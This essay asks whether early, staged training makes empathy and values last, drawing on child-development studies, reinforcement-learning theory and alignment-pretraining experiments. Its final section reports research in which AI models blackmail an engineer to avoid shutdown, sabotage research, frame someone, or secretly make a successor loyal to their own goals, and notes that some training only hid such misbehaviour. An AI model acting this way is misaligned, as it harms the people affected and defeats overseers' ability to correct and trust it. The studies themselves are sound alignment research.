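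Concern for others still has a prerequisite, though a weaker one. *Concern for others in the first year of life* (2013), an earlier paper from Davidov's group, argues that concern doesn't depend on reflecting on oneself. A rough, unspoken sense of where one's own body ends may be enough, and newborns already seem to have it. This means that a robot should be able to tell its own state from Ruth's before anyone expects it to care about hers, but not that it has to pass through a self-centered stage first.

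Both studies support one order, in which signs of concern come before effective help. This may simply be because a six-month-old can't carry a teddy bear across a room. On Davidov's reading, the motive changes little while the child's abilities grow, which is how an agent with an unchanging reward would develop. On Paulus's reading, the motive itself takes more than a year to form, so an advocate of staging can still ask what has to happen during that time.

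Vaish (2009) found that very young children sympathize with a victim who shows no emotion. A welfare estimate *Ŵ* based only on smiles and tears would miss what these children notice.

### The Bucharest experiment

The best human evidence on whether early experience has lasting effects comes from Romanian orphanages. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months, with an average age of 22 months, from six institutions. They drew names from a hat to decide who would go to foster families that the project had found and trained, and who would stay in usual care. Another 72 children, who lived with their biological families, served as a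 comparison group. The researchers did not prevent anyone from leaving an institution, and many children in usual care later moved to families, so the trial probably understates how much foster care helped.

*How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a review of the project, lists the ages before which foster care had its greatest impact. The age was 24 months for secure attachment to a caregiver, 20 months for teacher-rated social skills at age 8 and for competence at age 12, and 15 months for language. There doesn't seem to be one window for everything.

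The list includes only outcomes with a cut-off, so it can't show how many outcomes had no cut-off. Some benefits appear when researchers compare everyone sent to foster care with everyone left in usual care. At 16, the foster group was less irritable, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. That group includes many children who were older than 20 months when they moved, and the comparison doesn't tie the benefit to any particular age.

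The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence that foster care helped. The draw decided which children got a family, but their age at the move depended mainly on how old they were when the study began. Timing is also hard to separate from the amount of deprivation, as *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out. Suppose researchers test two eight-year-olds, one who moved at 12 months and one who moved at 30. The first moved earlier but has also had seven years of family life instead of five and a half. The foster group had only 68 children, so the exact month of a cut-off also deserves little weight.

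*Mechanisms of neuroplasticity* also contrasts critical periods with sensitive periods, when experience has stronger effects than it does later. The Bucharest cut-offs look more like sensitive periods, since children who moved later may still have gained something, though less. Still, a difference in competence that remains at age 12 has lasted through about ten years of later experience. Anyone who expects a continual learner to catch up once it has company needs to explain why these children hadn't caught up by then.

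None of the outcomes on the list directly measures concern for others. A child can be securely attached, or get on well with classmates, without being especially kind.

### What twins can and can't separate

In ordinary families, parents give children both their genes and their home, so kind mothers having kind children is only weak evidence that parenting causes kindness. Paulus and colleagues found that infants with more sensitive mothers showed a larger increase in concern for the experimenter between 10 and 14 months. They found no such link at other ages or for concern toward the mother, and the study could not control for shared genes.

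Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so if identical twins are more alike in empathy than fraternal twins, genes are probably the reason. *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children's affective knowledge* reports a meta-analysis of the eight twin studies available at the time. Genetic differences accounted for 35% of the variation in empathy, and the home that twins share accounted for almost none. Experiences that differ between twins, together with measurement error, accounted for 63%.

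Studies of DNA give a lower estimate than twin studies. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* used questionnaires from 46,861 customers of the testing company 23andMe. Genetic variation explained about 11% of the differences in their scores. This doesn't contradict the twin figure, because it counts only the variants such a study can detect. No single variant was statistically significant, so the study doesn't support the idea of an empathy gene.

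Children's homes may affect how well they read emotions more than how much they care about them. Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, asked 344 seven-year-old twins to identify emotions from faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal ones, which suggests that the skill depended on the shared home rather than genes. But the study had only 59 identical pairs, and an earlier study found that ten-year-olds' skill at reading faces was substantially heritable.

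The near-zero effect of a shared home on empathy is what Byrnes's view predicts for varied but ordinary households. This result supports only limited conclusions, because heritability describes differences within a group. Twenty robots with identical code would show a heritability of zero even if their empathy came entirely from the code. Similarly, if every twin in a study has someone who responds when they cry, the study can't measure how having such a person affects empathy.

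### Does anyone inherit the matching?

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks that every child with a caregiver learns the simplest form of affective empathy, the automatic process by which one person's wince makes another person wince. In Heyes's view, it looks innate because nearly all children learn it. *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018) makes this argument only about the automatic process, not about empathy in general as its title suggests. Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy, but points out that twin studies measure this matching together with understanding and self-control, so the inherited part could be an interest in people or a talent for staying calm.

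In Heyes's account, the matching is a set of learned links between how an emotion feels from inside and how it looks or sounds from outside. Crying is easy to link because a baby who cries feels distress and hears the sound at the same moment. Facial expressions are harder because babies can't see their own faces. To learn those links, babies need someone who reacts to the same event in the same way or a caregiver who copies their expressions. Western infants spend about 65% of their waking hours face to face with caregivers. During these exchanges, one matches the other about once a minute, and in 79% of cases the caregiver is copying the baby.

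Heyes finds evidence for learned empathy in newborns' contagious crying, which is usually cited as evidence that empathy is innate. Newborns cry more at the cries of other newborns than at those of older babies, and there is some evidence that they cry most at recordings of themselves. This pattern fits a response learned from hearing their own crying better than an instinct for responding to others' distress. One study found that babies cried less at their own cries, but Heyes suggests that they had grown used to the sound, having heard themselves only 30 seconds earlier.

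Heyes also cites studies in which rats froze at another rat's pain only if they had felt shocks themselves. This seems to conflict with Asada's description of a mouse that learned to fear a tone without ever having felt a shock.

In adults, an experiment from 1982 changed the matching within minutes. Some people felt distress whenever they saw another person in distress, and their empathic responses grew. Others felt pleasure at the same sight, and after 16 such trials they responded with indifference or with what the experimenters called "envious" and "sadistic" reactions. Heyes concludes that people can relearn or lose empathy at any age. This makes Heyes an awkward ally for advocates of staging. Caregivers matter a great deal on this account, but nothing they build is permanent. (A response that shifts after 16 trials may also shift back by the next morning.)

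The main opponents are Preston and de Waal, who hold that seeing another's emotion automatically activates the same emotion in the observer, and that evolution favored this because it made for better parents. They point out that animals catch emotions most readily from familiar companions. Heyes replies that cage mates have also been frightened together most often, so both theories predict this. The early concern in Davidov's study doesn't settle the question either, because caregivers who copy an infant once a minute have probably done so thousands of times by the time it is three months old.

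In *Instinct or gadget*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber complains that Heyes, in her wider theory of the mind, says very little about what the environment contributes to instincts. Instincts can need experience too, so evidence that matching depends on a caregiver doesn't show that evolution played no part in it. Genes might, for example, make babies quicker to link a smile with pleasure than with pain. Heyes considers such a bias possible but has found no evidence of one.

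Proponents of innate drives object that learned matching should wear off. *Against empathy-by-default* compares it to food. Tofu and feta look alike, but an adult who likes tofu doesn't come to like feta by mistake, because adults have learned to tell them apart. A competent learner should likewise stop confusing someone else's meal with its own. If Ruth winces a hundred times while nothing is wrong with the robot, her wince stops predicting anything about the robot's own state, and the learned link should fade unless something keeps renewing it. Heyes can answer that shared events and mirroring do renew the link, and that it does fade when they stop. Medical training, for instance, seems to reduce empathy. But then a robot would need continued shared events and mirroring for as long as anyone wanted it to feel with people.

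Even a permanent link would not be enough to make anyone kind, since the robot could still escape Ruth's pain by leaving the room.

### Company or a curriculum

The Bucharest trial changed more of a child's upbringing than any other experiment has, but its results don't show whether staging works. It compared foster families with usual care in an institution, and didn't vary the order of what happened inside the family. Similarly, if one robot spent its first two years in an empty warehouse, another spent them with Ruth, and the second turned out kinder, its designer would learn that company mattered. The designer still wouldn't know whether Ruth's cheerful days should have come before her bad ones, or whether she should have explained her moods less as the robot improved.

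The childhood evidence therefore supports the three ingredients of staging to very different degrees. A randomized trial supports care from a responsive adult, although it doesn't show whether affection, conversation or mirroring produced the effect. Periods of heightened learning have some support, but the timing of children's experiences is hard to separate from the amount. A planned order of lessons has almost no support, because no study here gave children the same experiences in different orders.

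The harm from deprivation is also weaker evidence against the other two positions than it first appears. The innate-drives view predicts that growing up without company causes harm, but it predicts that the harm depends on age only if the drives themselves follow a schedule. A robot with a fixed empathy reward also needs company, because it still has to learn what a tired person looks like.

To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to give two groups of children equal amounts of care and neglect, with the neglect early for one group and late for the other, which would be unethical.

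## Does early experience last in robots and small networks?

The experiment on order would be unethical with children, but it is easy to run on artificial agents in a simulator. It is unnecessary for the simplest agents, because the proof mentioned earlier shows that order eventually stops mattering for them.

### Why order washes out in a simple learner

A tabular Q-learner keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation. The number estimates how much future reward the action will bring. After every step, the learner updates one entry:

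new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (*r* + *γ* × *Q*<sub>next</sub>)

Here *α* is the learning rate, *r* is the reward the learner just received, *γ* is the discount factor, and *Q*<sub>next</sub> is the highest number in the table for the situation it is now in. The theorem, as stated in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers worlds with finitely many situations and actions and rewards of limited size. With probability 1, the table approaches the correct values if three conditions hold:

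- The learner never stops trying every action in every situation.
- The learning rates for each entry add up to infinity.
- The squares of those rates add up to a finite number.

The correct values depend only on the reward, the discount factor and how the world responds to actions. Two robots that meet the conditions therefore end up with the same table, whether Ruth's bad days came first, last or at random.

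Suppose the robot starts out expecting a reward of 10 for ignoring Ruth when she calls, and the true value is 0. If its learning rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, its estimate after 1,000 tries is about 0.01. If the rates are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only about 0.64, and the estimate never falls below 5. A constant rate of 0.1 would correct the mistake faster than either, but random variation in the rewards would keep the estimate fluctuating, which is why the third condition is there.

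The first condition follows from the second because rates of at most 1 can't add up to infinity over finitely many tries, as *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out. Exploration can still become rarer with time, and *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) works out how quickly it may decline for a given learning rate. For example, a robot that makes a random move with probability 1/*n* on its *n*th visit to a situation will keep exploring there forever. With probability 1/*n*², it will make fewer than two random moves there in total, on average.

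The theorem holds for any starting table, so it also covers a reward that changes and then settles. If *b* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and stays there, a table-based robot ends up with the same values as one that had 0.5 from the start. Staging the reward can change how quickly such a robot learns or what it does while learning, but not the values it finally learns.

Early experience has lasting effects only if something breaks the conditions. A neural network can do this because a single weight affects the estimates for many situations, so what the robot learns at breakfast can shape how it learns in other situations. Limited exploration can also do it. If the robot gave up approaching Ruth when she was crying after two bad attempts, it won't discover that the third would have gone well. Learning rates can fall too fast, as in the example above, and a designer who stops the learning preserves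 whatever mistakes remain. Finally, the robot partly chooses its own experience, so if it learns early on to stay in the kitchen, most of what it learns later will be about kitchens.

Real robots have all four features and run for a limited time, so their upbringing may still matter despite the theorem. The theorem shows only that anyone who expects a lasting effect should be able to name its cause.

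### The robot with blurred vision

The closest comparison with a physical robot is an experiment cited by Asada, in which the robot's vision starts blurred and gradually sharpens. Nagai, Kawai and Asada (2011), in *Emergence of mirror neuron system*, wanted to explain mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Nagai (2012), in *A Developmental Origin of the Mirror Neuron System*, reports that a robot without the gradual sharpening did not learn to match its own movements with another's.

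A follow-up paper, *Perceptual Development Triggered by its Self-Organization in Cognitive Learning* (Kawai, Nagai and Asada, 2012), explains how this works. An infant-like robot and a person faced each other, and each made one of six arm gestures, chosen at random. The person moved two or three seconds after the robot. The researchers first recorded 120 sets of visual data, then trained every version of the learner on them.

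The robot sorts the movements it sees into clusters and strengthens the link between the active cluster and the motor command the robot is carrying out. Early on, its vision is blurred in both space and time. This hides the person's delay and head movements, so the robot puts its own wave and the person's in the same cluster. When vision sharpens, the cluster splits in two, and both halves keep the link to the command for waving. A robot that starts with sharp vision puts the person's wave in a separate cluster. Because the person picks gestures at random, that cluster never becomes linked to any particular command.

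The pace at which the robot's vision sharpened also mattered. Over 20 trials per condition, schedules that started slowly and sped up produced clearer matching than steady schedules or ones that were fast at first. Waiting to sharpen vision until the robot's clusters had stopped changing for a while worked even better.

This is good evidence that early blur can help, but weaker evidence that early learning lasts. When a cluster splits, the program copies the old links to the new clusters, so the researchers built in the persistence. They also didn't test a version given the same blurred and sharp images in random order, and the runs varied in length.

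In Heyes's account of learned empathy, babies need shared events or a caregiver who copies them, but this robot learned to match gestures without either. It could see its own arms, though. It couldn't have learned to match smiles this way, because it never sees its own face and so couldn't confuse it with Ruth's.

### A caregiver who leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studied motivation directly. Its learner moves around a 5-by-5 grid containing obstacles and a green square, whose positions change every episode. The learner loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square, then leaves after 6,000 episodes.

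An ordinary learner soon stops going to the square, which is sensible because walking there takes effort and no longer brings reward. This fits Byrnes's view that a learned desire lasts only while it predicts reward.

The researchers gave a second learner an extra network, which they call an internalized social reward model. While the caregiver is present, the network learns to predict the caregiver's rewards. Afterward, its predictions replace them:

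*r* = *r*<sub>environment</sub> + *P* × *r*<sub>caregiver</sub> + (1 − *P*) × *r*<sub>internal</sub>

*P* is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. This learner kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver never left.

The internal reward also helped in new surroundings. After training with one obstacle, the learner spent another 6,000 episodes in grids with five, guided only by its internal reward. It did better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its results did not differ significantly from those of a learner that received the caregiver's true rewards in the new grids, although ten runs per condition could have missed a modest difference. The internal model's task is easier than the rest of the agent's, because it only has to recognize a good outcome, not plan a route to one. Similarly, a robot that could tell when Ruth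 was comfortable could work out how to make her comfortable in a new house.

In the prosocial task, another agent is trying to reach the square, but a boulder blocks the only path. The learner can pick up and move the boulder, and the caregiver rewards it when the other agent reaches the square. After 2,400 episodes, the caregiver leaves. The ordinary learner then stops helping, while the learner with an internal reward keeps clearing the path, even in grids it has never seen.

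This depends on the caregiver staying long enough. When the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the goal less often. It had learned to walk in loops that the undertrained model wrongly rewarded. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready to be alone when one more piece of feedback would not be worth giving. They also warn about what the caregiver praises. Rewarding the learner for moving the boulder, for instance, would teach it that moving boulders is the goal. Ruth might have the same trouble if she thanked the robot for picking up her glasses before it brought them to her.

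The learner keeps helping because it has saved a copy of the caregiver's reward and continues to reward itself, which doesn't require a critical period. Once the caregiver has gone, the learner in effect has a fixed empathy reward that nobody wrote by hand. In the navigation task, it did no better than the learner that kept receiving the original reward. Learning from a caregiver this way could therefore replace a hand-written *Ŵ*, but the experiment provides no evidence that it produces stronger or more durable care than a correct *Ŵ* would.

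The experiment was also an easy test of kindness, because helping took the learner just a few steps and it had no competing task. The caregiver left all at once instead of gradually withdrawing help, and the order of the lessons didn't vary.

### Early harm that later training doesn't undo

The best-known evidence for critical periods in networks comes from a 2017 study by Achille and colleagues, who trained networks to classify small photographs. At first they blurred the images by shrinking them from 32 pixels across to 8 and enlarging them again. After the blur ended, every network got 160 more passes through the sharp images, as many as a network that had never seen blur. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the damage was permanent, and the network made up to three times as many errors as one trained only on sharp images. A shorter period of blur did the most harm around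 the 30th pass and little or none later.

Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down pictures or scrambled labels. Pure noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on blur learns that pictures have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about pictures. By analogy, a robot might learn more lasting mistakes from living with someone who always hid her distress than from living in an empty house, though nobody has tested this.

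*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* later reproduced critical periods in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically, which makes it unlikely that they come from a quirk of a particular design. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) aims to identify when a critical period occurs during training, so that developers can use computationally intensive methods only when they help. It also cites evidence that a network's ability to combine information from different sources depends on seeing properly matched inputs early in training. If that holds for robots, one that could hear Ruth but not see her in its first months might remain bad at connecting her voice with her face.

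Early experience can have a lasting effect on agents that learn from reward. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let one version collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, that version still hadn't recovered.

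No practical system would train this way, but the researchers found a milder form of the problem in ordinary settings. They also tested whether poor experience was the cause by taking an agent that was failing because it updated its network too often and giving its stored experience to a fresh copy. The copy learned quickly, so the experience was good enough and the first network had lost the ability to learn from it.

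As a crude remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part or all of the network to random values but keep the record of past experience. The agent's performance drops after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps, often to a higher level than before. For one standard algorithm, resets raised the typical score on a set of movement tasks from 501 to 656.

Resets are a problem for anyone who wants the effects of an upbringing to last. After a reset, the new network learns from early and late experience together from its first update, so the original order largely disappears, and in these tasks the agent did better without it. If a robot learned kindness through an ordered first year, one routine reset could erase whatever the order had contributed. If the robot was just as kind after relearning from its records, the order hadn't been necessary.

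### Starting easy and starting small

Early experience can do lasting harm, but that does not mean a well-chosen early experience does lasting good. The evidence for benefits from planning the order of experiences is much weaker than the evidence for early damage.

Such results can easily be reversed by later work, as in the long debate over "starting small". In 1993 Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network learned an artificial grammar with embedded clauses only if it began with simple sentences or a limited memory. Kawai and colleagues cite this as evidence that an infant's limits can help it learn. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found that similar networks could learn such grammars without either restriction, and that starting small became a hindrance as they made the language more like English.

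Wu's 2020 study of curricula covered more than 25,000 models and found no benefit from easy-to-hard order in standard training. A likely reason, according to the study, is that different networks learned the same images in much the same sequence even when the training order was random, so they already had a curriculum of sorts. A robot that met Ruth's easy and hard days at random might likewise make sense of the easy ones first. Wu did find a benefit when training was short (1,760 steps or fewer, instead of 35,200). This is roughly what we would expect from the convergence theorem, since order has more influence on a learner that runs out of time.

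Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, changed the reward instead of the examples. They start from the idea that toddlers explore freely before they pursue particular goals. Their agents at first received a reward only for reaching a goal, and later also received one for getting closer to it. In the robot's case, Ruth's thanks for her glasses would come first, and only later would each step toward her count. The extra reward is

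*F* = *γ* × *Φ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

where *Φ* is higher the closer the agent is to the goal, *s* is its old position and *s*′ its new one. Moving away loses what moving closer gained, so the best overall behavior stays the same.

Park and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed rewards and with the reverse order. On a task in which a robotic arm reaches for a target, switching a quarter of the way through training scored 94. The fixed reward with hints scored 64, while the fixed reward without hints and the reverse order both scored 0. The result depended on the timing, as earlier switches scored about 66, hardly better than the fixed reward with hints. On a simulated moon landing, one of the three switching times averaged 63 with enormous variation, while the fixed rewards scored about 140. The best staged result also had an advantage because it was the best of three tries.

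These results show that order affects what an agent achieves. But the researchers chose the extra reward because it does not change the goal. Raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.5 changes which behavior is best, so the experiment provides little evidence about its effects.

### The same images in a different order

The strongest recent evidence that order matters comes from imitating an infant's eyesight. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gathered measurements of how human vision matures from birth to age 25 and used them to adjust the sharpness, contrast and color of a network's training images. Each pass through the images represented about two months of life.

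A test of the result used pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as an airplane covered in elephant skin. Adults classify these pictures by shape about 96% of the time. A network trained on normal images did so 34% of the time. A balanced version of the infant schedule raised this to 83% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about four percentage points. A milder version reached 70% and slightly improved accuracy. Networks trained on the infant schedule were also much more robust to noise, snow and images deliberately altered to fool them. Most of the gain came from contrast and little from blur, which earlier studies had emphasized.

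Lu and colleagues then shuffled the order of the sharpness, contrast and color levels. The network trained on the shuffled order relied less on shape than the one trained on the original order, especially later in training, so the benefit didn't come only from the variety of images. But their schedule lasted for all of training, and they didn't test whether the preference for shape would survive a long period of ordinary images afterward.

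Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*. Their networks spend the first 30% of training in an infant stage and the rest on ordinary images. Using video from a camera on a child's head, the researchers tried four combinations of network and training method. In all four, the staged networks recognized objects better than networks with a shuffled infant stage, by 2.7 to 16.4 percentage points, and better than networks with standard training, by 0.5 to 8.1 points. On ordinary photographs from another collection, standard training did slightly better in two of the four.

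Achille and colleagues found in 2017 that early blur did permanent harm, but they used heavy blur that ended abruptly and measured accuracy on sharp pictures. The newer studies improved the images gradually and mainly measured robustness. Both results could come from an early period that pushes a network toward large shapes and away from fine detail. Whether that harms or helps the network depends on what it has to do afterward. The infant schedules don't contradict Wu, who varied which pictures came first, not how clearly the network saw them.

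### Perception, skill and motivation

Only Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment is about what an agent ends up pursuing. Wu's curricula and the studies of blur, contrast and color are about perception, and the work on primacy bias and toddler-inspired rewards is about skill. The robot with blurred vision learned to recognize that another's gesture matched its own. This ability might one day contribute to cognitive empathy, but it gave the robot no reason to help.

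Better perception would still be useful. A robot whose early visual experience was well planned might read the neighbor's face more accurately in a dark hallway, and so have a better *Ŵ*. But with the same *b*, it would be no more willing to give up charging its battery to help the neighbor.

None of these studies compares staged and unstaged empathy rewards given the same amount of experience. The idea that early lessons in caring would outlast later ones therefore rests mostly on an analogy with vision, and that analogy may support the opposite conclusion. When a network was trained on scrambled labels, the effects were easy to correct later, but the effects of training on blurred images were not. Learning which outcomes are good for Ruth seems more like learning a label than learning the details of an image. If so, a robot could have a critical period for learning to recognize that she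 is upset, but not for learning to care about it.

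## Does early value training last in language models?

Developers first *pretrain* a language model on an enormous amount of text. In *post-training*, they fine-tune it (train it further) on a much smaller set of examples or rewards so that it follows instructions and behaves well.

Researchers have used these two stages to test whether values should be trained early or late, on networks far larger than those in the previous section. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to trying the model-raising proposal, though they measure general good conduct, such as refusing to help with a crime, and rarely empathy. RLVER did reward a language model for comforting people, but it didn't vary the timing of that training.

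If early training works better than late training, the cause could be the order itself, or the model that started early may have had more lessons or a different kind of lesson. Suppose Ruth starts teaching one robot in January by explaining things, and another in October by thanking it when it gets something right. If the first robot is kinder at New Year, the cause could be the earlier start, the extra months of lessons, or the explanations.

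### More feedback or earlier feedback

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 3.3 billion tokens of text. In their most successful method, an automatic scorer rated each sentence for offensiveness and marked it as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and the researchers then prompted it to produce only the good kind. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

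To test timing, they pretrained other models normally and used feedback only for the last half or the last tenth of the text. One task was to avoid outputting personal details, such as phone numbers. The leak score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. The difference was larger when another model searched for prompts that would cause leaks. The model with feedback throughout took ten rounds of attack to leak as much as a model given feedback late did after one round.

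The models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the text doesn't explain the result. The amount of feedback could, because the model that received feedback earlier got two or ten times as much of it. Korbak and colleagues themselves link good behavior to the amount of feedback. They didn't test whether the good behavior survived later training on something else.

### Safety lessons from the first step

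Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They had a language model rewrite harmful web pages so that the new versions explained the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what the picture means. The worst pages became polite refusals and moral lessons. The researchers also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful text, so that a search procedure called SafeBeam could discard any continuation that seemed likely to lead to the tag.

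The researchers measured the share of harmful requests that each model went along with. Before post-training, this was 44% for an ordinary model and 11% for a safety-pretrained one. After post-training that included safety examples, it was near zero for both. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8%, while the rate for the safety-pretrained model with SafeBeam was 8.4%. The models' similar rates after post-training therefore did not show how differently they would respond to further training.

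This is good evidence that values taught during pretraining can outlast later training, but it doesn't show that they have to be taught early. The safety material appeared from the first step to the last, and there was far more of it than post-training could supply. The rate was about 8% with warning tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags in fine-tuning alone. But the first model had apparently also been trained on the rewritten pages and moral lessons, so the timing of the tags can't explain the whole difference.

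The kind of content made a large difference. After the mathematics fine-tuning, and without the tags, the rates were:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing the harmful pages made the model less safe, probably because it never learned what a harmful request looks like. A robot that had only ever seen Ruth happy might have a similar problem. By Maini and colleagues' figures, the refusals took off 8.5 points and moral education took off 5.1, although they write that moral education brought the largest gain.

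The researchers compare their method to childhood, when people learn about violence and injustice in supervised settings and only after some sheltered years. But their model had no sheltered years, since it got the safety material from the start.

### Moving the start date

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, several of the same researchers (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) then had models read only safe text until they introduced the safety material. They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens, and introduced the safety material immediately, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never.

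With ordinary text generation, starting the safety material at 20% or 60% gave the safest results both before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model that never got the safety material was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the 20% start was best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately was usually better, perhaps because the model then had the most time to learn what the warning tag meant, but later starts worked better when attackers added strings of characters designed to stop the model from refusing.

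The result for ordinary generation is the best support for staged training in any of these studies. A short sheltered period followed by difficult subjects, with explanations, worked better than explanations from the start. More safety material can't be the reason, because the model that began receiving it 20% of the way through training got about a fifth less of it. Sam and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model without a basic grasp of language may learn only shallow rules about safety. They also didn't train a model on the same text as the 20% model in random order. Delaying the safety material changes the overall mixture as well as the order, so the mixture could explain the gain.

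### The final billion tokens

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a language model on text about AI affects how the model behaves. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

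The researchers generated articles, lectures and science fiction passages in which an AI faces such a choice and does the right thing. When this text made up about 1% of training, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced it only to 31%. The positive text also reduced bad choices from 40% to 6% on questions drawn from a textbook, for which the researchers had written no documents.

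They also varied when the model read the positive text:

| When the model read the positive text | Amount (tokens) | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| Only in the last tenth or so | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| Only in a final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |

Before post-training, the model trained on the text only at the very end did better than the one trained on it throughout, even with a tenth as much text. After post-training, the model trained on it throughout was slightly ahead. When the researchers instructed both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, they tied at 9%.

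The two late schedules come closest to isolating timing because they used the same half-billion tokens, and the later one again did better. But that text made up half of what the model read at the very end and only about 1% of what it read in the stage before. Tice and colleagues also raised the learning rate again for the final billion tokens. Either difference could explain the advantage, and each result comes from a single training run. Nobody gave a model the half-billion tokens only at the beginning, which is the comparison an advocate of early training needs most.

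Training a model on the text throughout, rather than only late, seemed to make the text's effect more durable. Post-training raised that model's rate of bad choices by 4 points, compared with 18 and 14 points for the two models trained on the text late. The difference could come from starting early or from training on eleven times as much text.

Surprisingly, a model trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining made fewer bad choices after post-training (27%) than one trained without extra text (35%). Models trained on it only late made more, about 45%. This may be because early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier for post-training to target. The early bad examples did no lasting harm on this test, so they were more like the scrambled labels that image classifiers recovered from than the blurred pictures that damaged them permanently.

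The differences between models lasted through another 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on quiz questions and Python code, but they were fairly narrow. The positive text hardly changed the models' scores on the main personality traits, so the models may have learned what an AI should choose in certain emergencies without developing a different character. Ordinary stories worked much less well than the targeted documents, even when the researchers rewrote *Huckleberry Finn* to include a steadfast AI companion.

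### Explaining or rehearsing

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, come closest to comparing teaching with rewarding the tested behavior. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One of their tests measures whether the AI resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds emails about the engineer's affair. Two other tests give it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

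Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always behaved well, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. When the answers also gave ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits of other situations, and mostly made the problem harder to detect.

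The researchers then tried conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. In Ruth's house, this would mean discussing whether Ruth should open a letter addressed to her sister, instead of practicing leaving Ruth's letters alone. Three million tokens of advice worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of practice, and the model trained on advice did best in the audits.

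This comparison is about the kind of content, since both sets of examples came after pretraining. The more effective set was also much smaller. A further check shows the effect of content even more clearly. As a final step, Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

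In another experiment, by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories involved blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Stories had failed in Tice's experiment, but those models were small, and much of the text was plot and scenery, while Kutasov's stories described the AI's reasons and state of mind. The two teams also measured different things. Tice's most effective documents closely resembled the test questions, and there was no separate audit like the one that exposed the weakness of rehearsal.

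Order may still matter within these later stages. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. So earlier training can affect what a model learns from later training. But showing that the order was responsible would require training a model on the same documents after fine-tuning.

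Targeted training can also have effects beyond the tests it was optimized for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception. Each agent optimized its method on public benchmarks, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations.

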